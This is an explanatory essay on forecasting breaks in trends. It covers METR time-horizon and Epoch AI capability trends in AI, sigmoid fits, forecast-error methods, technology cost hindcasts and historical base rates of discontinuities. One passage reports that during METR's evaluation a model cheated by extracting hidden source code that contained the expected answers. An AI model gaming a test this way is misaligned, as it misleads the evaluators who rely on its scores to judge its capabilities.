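GPT-4's horizon was slightly shorter on the larger task set and GPT-5's was clearly longer, so the change of tasks alone made the trend line steeper. In March 2026 METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had affected the measurements. A test for a break in this series should use values from a single task set and method version.

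### Other explanations for the bend

joelbkr, who works on the time-horizon project, doubts that better training is the main reason for the bend in METR's chart. Many people credit reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by making many attempts that a program scores. He suggests three other explanations.

One explanation is the selection of tasks. Developers train AI systems on tasks that a program can check easily, and evaluators prefer the same kind, so the tests have come to resemble the training. The measured progress is real but covers a shrinking share of what people do at work. Epoch AI concedes much of this, noting that the three series with an acceleration come mostly from programming and mathematics. The steady progress on WeirdML V2 is also consistent with this explanation, because recent training has not concentrated on work with so few attempts and no tools. The explanation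 limits how far the break extends, but it does not cast doubt on the break in coding. An author whose scenario is about automated programming can reasonably start from the faster trend, while one writing about office work in general needs separate evidence that AI progress on such work sped up.

The harder tasks in METR's set may also favour AI systems. In some of them, the system can run a scoring program any number of times and adjust its work until the score rises. Horizons would then climb faster once models became good enough to reach those tasks, even if the models themselves were improving no faster. This could explain part of the bend in METR's series, but it is a less convincing explanation for a bend in an index that combines many other benchmarks.

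Finally, the bend may be luck. joelbkr argues that with about 20 effective data points, nobody can reliably tell a break from a noisy continuation, though he adds that luck becomes less plausible as data come in. The break in the Capabilities Index was found in data that ended in December 2025, when the record score was 155.1 in Epoch AI's latest edition. By 9 June 2026 the record had reached 162.5, a rate of 15 points a year. At the pre-2024 rate it would have reached about 159.2, just below the 90 percent interval for the June model's score. The December score is also uncertain by about two points, so half a year of data can't exclude luck, but these later scores, which weren't used to find the break, support the faster rate.

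### A sigmoid fitted to the same chart

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's original data. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

where h is the horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling. Such a curve rises fastest at its *inflection point*, where it has reached exactly half its ceiling, and then slows. METR had argued that any inflection lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

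The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential curve. This comparison depends almost entirely on the newest models, because the errors are measured in minutes and then squared. A 10 percent miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 162 minutes, is about 16 minutes, or 262 when squared, while a 10 percent miss on GPT-4 is half a minute, or 0.3 when squared. Even a curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero would add only 1.9 to the mean over 15 models. A single miss of about 71 minutes on the newest model would be enough to produce METR's 339.93.

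METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10 percent error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues therefore scored the curve on errors that METR had not tried to minimize. Their scoring method is defensible for forecasting next year's horizon in hours, since the latest models are probably the best guide to that. But it is a poor way to judge whether growth has been exponential since 2019, because the first four years hardly affect the result.

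The paper's second model gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It treats a system's horizon as the product of the basic language model's capability and the gain from reasoning, each of which follows its own sigmoid. When one levels off, the next can take over, so the product may look exponential for years. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. Like the separate lines in the hindcast, this model treats reasoning as a new source of growth, but one that also levels off. Growth then continues only if another advance of similar size arrives, and Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether one will.

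The paper's stated aim is to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. It calls continued exponential growth plausible and says that data alone cannot rule out either view. It calculates all its errors on the same data used to fit the curves, and its two-part model has more parameters than METR's line. The paper calls the comparison of errors unfair because each method minimizes something different, and it says that multiplying the two parts still needs substantial testing.

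The simple sigmoid predicts a ceiling, which later measurements could check. The curve is at half its ceiling on the inflection date. Around that date, METR measured 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so half the ceiling must be about 100 minutes and the full ceiling about 200. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last of the 15 models, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR added that result in December, before the paper's date of 9 February 2026. That result alone could not refute the curve, because its 95 percent interval ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, which includes 200.

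METR measured later models on the larger set of tasks, so the ceiling must be converted before they can be compared with it. GPT-5 scored about 3 hours on that set instead of 137 minutes, and the same adjustment raises the ceiling to about 4.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours, with an interval that begins at 5 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16. These results came within months, and they mean the simple sigmoid's ceiling was almost certainly too low.

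By then METR's test was reaching its limits. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators counted attempts to cheat, and METR trusts neither figure. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer (METR, 2026). These problems make it difficult to say how far recent models are above the sigmoid's ceiling, but even the lowest estimate is more than double it.

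The two-part model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier results can't distinguish the two forecasts, and later results fall in the range where the old task set was running out of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America, the new chart includes longer tasks and shows some capabilities still improving exponentially. That is some evidence against a plateau in 2026, at least on tasks that a program can check, although a sigmoid with a higher ceiling would still fit.

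### A run of errors in the same direction

Economic forecasters face the same problem every month and can't wait years for a break test to settle it. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, look for breaks in the forecast errors themselves. Suppose a forecaster keeps extending an old trend. A mistake in one month's data will cause one large error, and then the errors will return to normal. A lasting jump in level will cause errors of roughly the same size every month. If the slope has changed by c a month, the errors will grow from about c to 2c and then 3c.

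After one large error, the forecaster adds a correction for that month alone, so that the error doesn't distort the estimated trend, and extends the old trend again. If the next error is also large and in the same direction, the forecaster tests whether a lasting shift in level or a new trend can replace the two corrections. If the trend had not changed and the errors were independent, two consecutive errors would both be significant at the 1 percent level and in the same direction in only about one of every 20,000 pairs.

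Castle and colleagues tried this on British consumer prices. Annual inflation began to climb in mid-2021 and peaked above 9 percent in late 2022, and the Bank of England made large forecast errors during that period. A trend fitted to prices from 2010 to March 2021 gave forecasts that were clearly too low in April and May 2021. A steeper trend then forecast prices well until September. A second pair of errors came in October and November, and a third in April and May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. The trend chosen after the third pair forecast the price level up to September 2023, 16 months ahead, with a typical error of 0.47 percent. It also captured the peak in inflation and the first eight monthly falls. Another error in October 2023 showed that price rises had slowed.

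In *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024* (2025), an earlier version of the study, Castle, Doornik and Hendry count only seven large errors over the three years, whereas the uncorrected trend would have failed month after month. However, they made these forecasts afterwards, when they already knew about the surge. They also admit that the fall in inflation was partly built in, because annual inflation compares prices with those of a year earlier, which were already high. The method detects a break soon after it happens but gives no warning of the next one, so each new trend worked only until prices departed from it again.

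A break in trend can be detected sooner when it is large relative to the noise. Castle and colleagues simulated series with 80 observations before a change in slope. One new observation was enough to detect a change of four times the noise per period in more than 90 percent of trials, and two were enough for a change of twice the noise. In both cases, detection became reliable once the gap between the old trend and the data reached about four times the noise.

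The same rule gives a rough estimate of how long a break in AI progress would take to detect. In Epoch AI's data on reasoning models, a new record arrived about every 53 days, and the records scatter by about 1.2 points around their trend line. An acceleration like that of 2024, which added about 7 points a year, would put each new record about one point further from the old trend. The gap would reach four times the scatter after four or five records, or about eight months. A change half that size would take about twice as long. The true delays are probably longer, because the index has far fewer than 80 data points before any recent break.

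A slowdown would take at least as long to confirm. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, no model had beaten the record set twelve weeks earlier, on 9 June. But nearly fifteen weeks passed without a record between December 2024 and March 2025, and the next record was within half a point of the trend line.

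## Measuring how far the scenario lies outside normal forecast error

The neighbour's scenario put the rent 341 euros above its trend. Whether that is a large departure depends on how far rents normally end up from their trend after five years. If they usually miss it by 50 euros, the scenario needs something unusual, such as the metro station, but if they usually miss it by 300, ordinary ups and downs could bring the rent to 1,500 euros without any break in the trend. The analyst should divide the departure by the normal error of trend forecasts of the same kind and length. That error grows with the length of the forecast and shrinks as the record behind it gets longer.

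### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

How fast the forecast error grows depends on how long shocks last. Forecasters usually extend a trend by fitting a fixed line and treating each year's deviation from it as temporary. If the rent is 40 euros above the line this year, they expect it to be back on the line next year. Under this assumption, a forecast for twenty years ahead is as certain as one for next year, apart from uncertainty about where the line runs.

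The alternative is a *random walk with drift*, a series that moves by a fixed average step plus a random shock each period:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, μ is the average step, or drift, and n(t) is the shock in year t. Shocks accumulate in this model. If the landlord adds an extra 40 euros this year, next year's increase starts from the higher rent. Shocks in different years partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of years. It is twice the size of a typical single shock after 4 years and five times after 25 years.

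Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the random walk forecasts technology costs better on average than a fixed line, especially a few years ahead. Most of their series are too short for a formal test to tell the two models apart, so the case for the random walk rests on its forecasting record. The choice of model matters for scenarios because an analyst who takes the scatter around a fixed line as the normal error will find almost any long-range departure extreme.

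### The formula for the error

Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes and wants to forecast τ years ahead. She takes the latest value and adds τ average steps. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and if a single year's shock has a standard deviation of K, the sum of τ independent shocks has a variance of K² × τ. Her estimate of the average step is also slightly off, because past shocks affected it. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and since she repeats the step τ times, the mistake contributes K² × τ²/m. Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives the typical size of the error:

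K√(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root would remain even if the record were endless. The second arises because the trend's rate is estimated from a limited record. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so if a forecaster looks as many years ahead as she has past changes, half of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the trend's true rate. At longer horizons, that uncertainty contributes more than half.

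The forecaster also has to estimate K from the record. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by comparing the errors with Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but assigns more probability to large errors when m is small.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household goods and food, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then made hindcasts for each technology, using six consecutive years of data, which give five yearly changes, to forecast every later year in the record. They moved the window forward one year at a time and repeated the process. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

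These technologies differ widely in speed and volatility. Milk improved by about 0.02 log units a year with a K of 0.02, while computer memory improved by 0.45 with a K of 0.38. (A fall of 0.10 log units is about 9.5 percent, and a fall of 1 divides the cost by 2.7.) Dividing each error by the technology's own volatility made it possible to pool all the errors. Technologies that improved faster generally had larger yearly shocks, so a departure of a given percentage is weaker evidence against a scenario when the trend is fast.

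The errors grew with the forecast's length much as the formula predicts, but they were too large at every length, with squared errors about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to *autocorrelation*, a tendency for one year's shock to carry over into the next. If a shock of size v brings a further θ × v the year after, its lasting effect is (1 + θ) × v. The formula assumes independent shocks, so it makes the forecast look too certain. With θ set to 0.63, the predicted errors roughly matched the observed ones at all lengths up to 20 years, and the pooled errors closely followed the predicted distribution. For long forecasts from long records, this value makes the typical predicted error about 38 percent larger.

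The figure of 0.63 is less secure than the rest of the method because Farmer and Lafond fitted it to the same errors they then used it to explain. When they estimated θ separately for each technology and averaged the results, they got only about 0.25, which a statistical test rejected as too low for the observed errors. The higher value may also make up for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time.

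Several of the records contain breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model them, but the hindcasts included the periods when they occurred, so the measured errors reflect their effect. They found that breaks occur but are not large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. This supports the weak form of the objection to scenarios that depart from trends, at least for technologies like these. It also limits that objection, because the errors are large even when the method works.

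There is less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data, and technologies with long records supply far more forecasts than those with short ones. Milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond dealt with the overlap by simulating thousands of artificial data sets with the same structure. They also found that giving every technology equal weight made little difference, and that removing a random half of the technologies did not change the pattern.

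### The solar forecast from 2013

In 2013 a solar module, the panel without its mounting, wiring or installation, cost 82 cents per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes for it, with an average fall of 0.10 log units and a K of 0.15. Suppose someone had presented a scenario in which modules cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. The trend predicts a fall of 17 × 0.10 = 1.7 log units, to about 15 cents, so the departure is 1.7. The typical error after 17 years is

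0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.76

The departure is 2.2 times the typical error, and the chance of an error at least that large in that direction is roughly 2 percent. With a θ of 0.63, the typical error rises to 1.03, the ratio falls to 1.65, and the chance becomes about 5 percent, the figure Farmer and Lafond give. If the analyst had used a fixed line with temporary noise of 0.15, the departure would have been eleven times the typical error and the scenario would have looked impossible.

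The 5 percent depends on treating solar like other technologies. Using solar's own estimated θ of 0.05 would lower the chance to about 2 percent, but Farmer and Lafond prefer the pooled value because a single short record can't give a reliable estimate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) later used 41 years of solar prices, which gave a faster average fall of 0.121 and a K of 0.153. With those figures and the paper's θ of 0.23 for time trends, the chance of no fall in 17 years is about 1 percent. Reasonable inputs therefore give a chance of 1 to 5 percent, which is low, but not so low that a large investor in solar factories could ignore the scenario.

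A price of 2.7 cents in 2030 is as far below the trend as 82 cents is above it, so the method also gives a 5 percent chance of a price that low or lower. Measured against the trend and its normal errors, a thirtyfold fall was as unlikely as a halt in 2013, though many people would probably have thought the halt much more plausible.

For a technology cost, the formula also gives a rough estimate of the chance that a scenario comes true without a break. If the scenario lies within about one typical error of the trend, ordinary shocks could easily produce it, and the objection that it requires a break fails. If it lies three or four typical errors away, almost all of its probability has to come from a break. The formula doesn't fully separate shocks from breaks, though, because the θ of 0.63 comes from records that include some breaks. An analyst who adds a separate allowance for breaks will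 therefore count part of the risk twice.

### What happened to solar prices

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that modules cost about 26 cents per watt by 2023, in 2020 dollars. That is about 23 cents in 2013 dollars, assuming general prices rose roughly 12 percent between 2013 and 2020. The 2013 forecast had a median of 30 cents for 2023. The outcome was 0.26 log units below that median, or about a third of the typical error with autocorrelation included.

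The forecast did well, but its 95 percent range for 2023 was so wide, from about 7 cents to 1.26 dollars, that it could hardly have failed. A single result inside that range is little evidence of whether the range was the right width. The comparison also depends on which market's price one uses. Baumgärtner and Farmer treat module costs as essentially global, but they put Chinese modules at about a sixth of the price in protected markets such as Japan. That gap is larger than the fall the trend predicted for the whole decade.

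### How the length of the record changes the verdict

The result in this example depends heavily on solar's long record. The table shows how the chance of no fall over 10 years would change if forecasters had a shorter record, with the average fall kept at 0.10 and K at 0.15. The table uses the simple formula, which ignores autocorrelation, and accounting for it would raise all the chances.

| Past yearly changes (m) | Typical error after 10 years, in log units | Chance of no fall in 10 years |
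|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 14.5% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 8.5% |
| 20 | 0.58 | 5.1% |
| 33 | 0.54 | 3.7% |

The scenario and its distance from the trend are the same in every row. The objection that costs have always fallen is serious when the record contains 33 changes, but a record of only five still leaves the scenario about a one in seven chance. Most of the reduction in that chance comes from the early changes in a record, since even an endless record would lower it only to about 1.8 percent.

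More frequent measurements don't make up for a short record when estimating a long-run rate. In a random walk, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. Five years of monthly prices would therefore give a better estimate of volatility than five years of annual prices, but no better an estimate of the long-run rate.

If a trend has recently changed, the new rate may be closer to the truth, but anyone who measures departures from it has a very short record to rely on. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in its index of AI capabilities began in 2024, which leaves little more than two years of data. For a forecast five years ahead, a record of two yearly changes makes the sum under the root 5 + 25/2 = 17.5, compared with 5 + 25/33 = 5.8 for a record of 33. If the volatility is the same, the typical error is about 1.7 times as large. Critics and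 defenders who appeal to the recent trend should therefore expect larger misses, and a departure of a given size counts for less against a scenario.

A longer record helps only if the same process produced all of it. Farmer and Lafond tested this by lengthening their window from 4 yearly changes to 16. The errors shrank about as much as they would if drift and volatility had stayed constant, so the longest available record worked best in their data. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for windows beyond 16, and a longer record could still make forecasts worse where the causes have changed, as they did for economic growth around 1880.

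### Later tests

Lafond and colleagues applied the same approach to *experience curves*, which relate a technology's cost to the total amount ever produced instead of to the date. They used 51 technologies, almost all from the earlier study, and the errors again behaved roughly as predicted. They also found that the two kinds of forecast usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. Production tends to grow at a steady percentage rate, so forecasting from total output is much like forecasting from the date. The result shows that the error formula also works when forecasts are based on production instead of time, but it is hardly an independent test because the data are mostly the same.

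In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used experience curves to make hindcasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95 percent ranges. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate, but their ranges were wide enough to allow for this because the record was short and volatile. Each forecast used the amount of the technology actually installed later, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

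Way and colleagues also looked at 2,905 projections of solar system costs for 2010 to 2020 from the large computer models used in climate policy. On average, these had costs falling by 2.6 percent a year, and none had them falling by as much as 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. If system costs had the same trend and volatility as modules, the average projection was only about one typical error above the trend, which is too little to dismiss it on its own. But even the one with the fastest fall was half a typical error above the trend, and only about 30 percent of outcomes should lie that far above it or further. The modellers call these projections rather than forecasts, but as a set they left out most of the outcomes that seemed possible from the record. Actual costs were almost one typical error below the trend.

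In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked past forecasts by experts and statistical models for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the observed costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer. However, both kinds of forecast underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once.

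The formula treats each technology's shocks as independent, which is a problem when errors share a cause. If one policy change makes solar, wind and batteries all cheaper than expected, the three misses are closer to one surprise than to three. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers warn that they studied correlated technologies over one particular period. The later tests are also related through their authors. Farmer is an author of three of these later papers, including the one with Baumgärtner, and Way, his co-author on one of them, also worked on the comparison with experts.

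### Where the error estimate is too small

Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved, judging improvement from complete records that a forecaster at the time would not have had. Among the 13 technologies they dropped were crude oil, whose price had no clear trend, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster who extended a few years of falling costs in such a series would have made errors that the study doesn't count. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, so a technology whose costs have fallen for a few years may not be an improving one. Even among the technologies Farmer and Lafond kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though they had much less data at that range.

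Researchers gathered the records from published studies according to what was available, and Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, because people who write about cost declines tend to choose technologies that have them. Many of the chemical series come from a single consultancy book published in 1972. The prices also leave out some changes in quality, as with television sets. Most importantly, nearly all the data are costs or prices. The form of the error formula follows from the random walk and could suit many other series, but its good record comes from technology costs. A forecaster who wants to use it for birth rates or AI test scores first needs hindcasts on those series, and should not reuse the value of 0.63 for θ without them.

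A technology's total cost can also start to fall more slowly for reasons that can't be seen in its past values. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into turbines, which have become about 4 percent cheaper each year, and the rest of the installation, which has not become cheaper. As turbines become a smaller share of the total, it must fall more slowly, and they expect it to level off at about 35 dollars per megawatt-hour. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12 percent a year, so they expect no such floor. Someone who fitted a random walk to the total cost of wind power would treat the slowdown as an unlikely series of shocks, though it is predictable from the costs of the two parts. With young technologies, it may be unclear how to divide up the costs. *The structure of technological learning* shows that for electrolyzers, several defensible divisions lead to materially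 different forecasts from the same assumed rate of learning. The error formula assumes a single model, so it leaves out this uncertainty.

Finally, the hindcasts contain only the kinds of break that happened to these technologies in these years. A worldwide ban on a product, a war that closed its main factories or an invention that replaced most of the labour in making it could move costs much further from the trend than any shock in the sample did. The formula gives such events no probability beyond what past volatility implies. This matters little for a scenario one typical error from the trend, because ordinary shocks can produce it. For a scenario four typical errors away, the computed chance is close to zero, and the real chance depends almost entirely on how likely a break is.

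## Estimating the chance of a break within the period

The tenant's calculation used an invented figure, a 10 percent chance each year that the rent trend breaks. A forecaster with a real trend needs evidence for that number, such as how often comparable series have broken and how long the trend has already lasted. Estimates of the chance of a break within five years can range from half a percent to over 70 percent. Most of the difference comes from choices about what counts as a break, which series are comparable, and when the trend began.

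### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 case studies, including bridges, explosives, cotton gins and chess programs. It measures the size of a discontinuity, or sudden jump, in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800. The rise of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

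The group found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in 20 of the trends, including 39 of at least a hundred years. Many occurred in records so sparse or noisy that a large departure from the trend was not very surprising. The researchers therefore labeled a discontinuity robust only if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both robust and larger than a century. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, which represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. About a third of the trends had at least one such discontinuity.

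That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. They asked for suggestions and offered bounties for good ones. AI Impacts calls its result a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends. There is also some downward bias, because several records cover short periods and may miss jumps outside them. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, adds that the team found many discontinuities where it wasn't particularly looking for them. She concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

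The same data give very different rates depending on whether discontinuities are counted per year or per data point. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, which gives about a 0.5 percent chance of one over five years. But 1.4 percent of new data points were discontinuities of this kind. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities gets a new record about every 53 days, or 34 times in five years, and at 1.4 percent each the chance of at least one discontinuity would be 38 percent. Neither rate transfers well to AI. The rate per data point draws on some historical records with decades or centuries between points, so one of those points covers far more time than a new AI record does. The yearly rate transfers poorly because a year of AI research now involves far more work than a year of medieval bridge building did.

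The investigation also counts only jumps of at least ten years' progress, which makes its results hard to apply here. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would multiply it by more than 100,000. A scenario in which AI systems arrive two years ahead of trend needs a far smaller jump, which the investigation wouldn't count. Neither of the two AI trends it covers, chess and image recognition, had a ten-year jump. Yet Grace mentions a chess program that was four years ahead of trend in 2008, and AlexNet, which made image recognition famous in 2012, was also a few years ahead. Smaller jumps may be fairly common in AI, but the investigation provides no rate for them.

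### Jumps in level and changes of rate

A discontinuity need not change the growth rate, so counting discontinuities is not the same as counting breaks. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but according to Grace it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger one. The jump equals about 400 years of progress if one assumes that ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years if one extends a steepening curve, which fits the earlier warships better.

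Land speed records show the reverse. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the record's growth rate jumped from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. When the researchers treated the whole history as one straight line, they found no discontinuity of even ten years, because no single record was far above the long-run average. A forecaster who counted only discontinuities would have missed one of the sharpest breaks in the collection.

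Grace also gives a rougher count of changes in rate. She saw a fairly sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if the relationship is real, a jump in level is a warning that the rate may have changed too. The 15 trends are 39 percent of the total, but the changes could have occurred at any point in their recorded histories, some of which go back thousands of years. If the records covered 150 years on average (an invented figure), 39 percent would correspond to a yearly chance of about 0.3 percent and a five-year chance of about 1.6 percent.

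People sometimes cite the rarity of jumps as evidence against AI scenarios that don't involve one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low". It also explains that if AI systems sped up the work of improving AI, this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. The relevant base rate for such a scenario is therefore how often growth rates have changed, rather than how often levels have jumped.

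### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from an encyclopedia's list of histories of technology, which was presumably compiled without discontinuities in mind. He judged that 19 of the technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 (24 percent) had a big discontinuity, including aviation, radar and aluminium production. He based his judgments mostly on the encyclopedia entry for each technology, and he suspected that his interest in the subject had led him to see too many discontinuities.

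His yearly rates depend heavily on the starting date. If the count starts at the first mention of each technology, the average wait for the first big discontinuity was 1,055 years, a rate of about 0.1 percent a year. If it starts in 1750, or when the technology began if that was later, and leaves out the printing press, the average wait was 88 years, a rate of more than 1 percent a year. Both rates apply only to technologies that had a big discontinuity. The later start makes more sense for a forecast about modern industry.

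A member of AI Impacts replied that the two percentages measure different things. The group's 32 percent was the share of strong candidates that passed a detailed check, while Sempere's 24 percent was closer to the share of all technologies that would become candidates. Sempere had made a similar adjustment by assuming that a third of his twelve big cases would pass the detailed check, which gave 4 in 50, or 8 percent. AI Impacts had confirmed discontinuities in three of the eight technologies that appeared on both lists, but Sempere pointed out that eight cases are too few to distinguish a rate of a third from one somewhat higher or lower.

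The AI Impacts researcher also noticed that some of the 50 entries were broad, such as robotics, and others narrow, such as condoms. A broad field contains many separate technologies, so it is more likely to have a discontinuity somewhere. Sempere checked this and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each kind, although medium-sized ones were more common in the broad fields. In another exchange, a critic accepted 24 percent as reasonable for a field's whole history but defended a 5 percent chance of a discontinuity around the time AI reaches human level. The two figures are consistent because a discontinuity could happen at many other times in a field's history. The critic added that heavy investment makes discontinuities less likely, since many researchers will already have found the easy improvements.

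That last argument seems plausible for AI today, but it leaves the size of the adjustment open. Sempere adjusted in the opposite direction, to a 30 percent chance that AI has a large, robust discontinuity at some point, and said that he had not done so in a principled way. The main lesson of the exchange is that a base rate needs a stated period. If a quarter of technologies have a big jump, a forecaster still has to divide by the length of their histories to estimate the chance of one in the next five years.

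### Breaks in economic series

Economists have tested for breaks more formally, and on series chosen for other reasons. In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1994) examined 76 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices and interest rates. For each series they fitted an equation that predicts one month's value, usually a growth rate, from the previous six, then tested whether its coefficients had changed at some unknown date. The test tries every date in the middle 70 percent of the record and keeps the one with the strongest evidence of a change. Because the test searches across many dates, the threshold for a single coefficient is 2.95 standard errors, compared with 1.96 when the date is known in advance, as Stock explains in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle* (2004).

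Half of the 76 series failed the test, when only about 5 percent would have failed if all had been stable. The published 1996 version also reports "substantial instability in a significant fraction" of the models. If half of all series break at least once in 35 years, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is about 2 percent and the five-year chance a little under 10 percent. In Stock's later results for ten quarterly series from 1959 to 2002, six had a break, which also works out to about 2 percent a year.

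However, not all of these breaks are changes of trend. Stock and Watson also ran tests sensitive to shifts in a series' average, found evidence of them in few series, and concluded that such shifts were not a major feature of the data. More often, the change was in how one month's movement carried over into the next. Whether American GDP growth had a break depends on the definition. Stock found no sign of one in its equation, but growth became much less volatile, with its standard deviation falling from 2.7 percentage points in the 1970s to 1.5 from 1990 to 2001. An estimate of the chance that average growth will change should probably be below 2 percent a year.

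The estimate could also be too low, because the test looks for only one break per series and can miss small ones. Breaks also come in clusters, which makes the yearly average misleading. Three of the six breaks that Stock found, in employment and two interest rates, date from the first half of 1981. The chance of a break may be much less than 2 percent in a calm period and much more during a change in monetary policy.

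Knowing that breaks are common did not help much with forecasting. Stock and Watson compared sixteen forecasting models, some with fixed coefficients and others that adapted to recent data at different speeds. Models that kept their coefficients fixed, or re-estimated them on the whole record each month, gave the best forecasts for 57 percent of the 5,700 pairs of series. Models that adapted quickly were rarely best, since a model that responds to every surprise follows noise as well as real breaks. The comparison may understate the value of adapting for longer forecasts, because it covered only forecasts one month ahead, and a changed trend adds little error in that time.

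*Forecasting When Pattern Changes Occur Beyond the Historical Data* (Carbone and Makridakis, 1986) reports more success from adjusting each forecast to the series' own past pattern changes. A series' past can also supply a base rate without a search for comparable cases: the number of breaks divided by the length of the record. This works for a long record with several breaks. AI progress since 2019 has perhaps one, the acceleration of 2024. One break in seven years suggests a yearly risk of 14 percent and a roughly even chance of another break within five years, but a rate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low.

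### Using the trend's own age

When comparable series are hard to find, a forecaster can fall back on the trend's age. Suppose a trend has lasted t years and will last T years in total. If we know nothing about where in its life we are, the fraction already past, t/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than t + s, which means that the fraction already past is greater than t/(t + s). The chance of that is

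P(ends within s years, given t so far) = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

This is a precise form of Lindy's rule. When s equals t, the probability is one half, so the trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the rule with two geysers. One last erupted 100,000 years ago, so nobody expects it to erupt in the next hour. The other last erupted ten minutes ago, so the formula gives it a 60/(10 + 60), or 86 percent, chance of erupting in that hour. The post then applies the rule to AI. It dates the current era of rapid progress from 2019, which made the trend seven years old in 2026, and gives a 22 percent chance (2/(7 + 2)) that it ends within two more years.

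The result depends on the starting date. The post also mentions 2017 as a possible start, which would lower the chance to 2/11, or 18 percent. But the rule, as the post states it, counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If progress sped up in 2024, the present trend was only two years old in 2026, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(2 + 2), or 50 percent. Over five years, the chance is 42 percent with the 2019 date and 71 percent with the 2024 date. Under Lindy's rule, then, a forecast that extends the recent acceleration relies on a trend with a short life expectancy.

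A trend can end by speeding up as well as by slowing down. The post uses the rule to argue against people who expect AI progress to level off soon, but the rule's 22 percent chance of a break within two years covers both directions. If they are equally likely, the rule implies an 11 percent chance of a slowdown in that time.

### Gott's argument and the six old dogs

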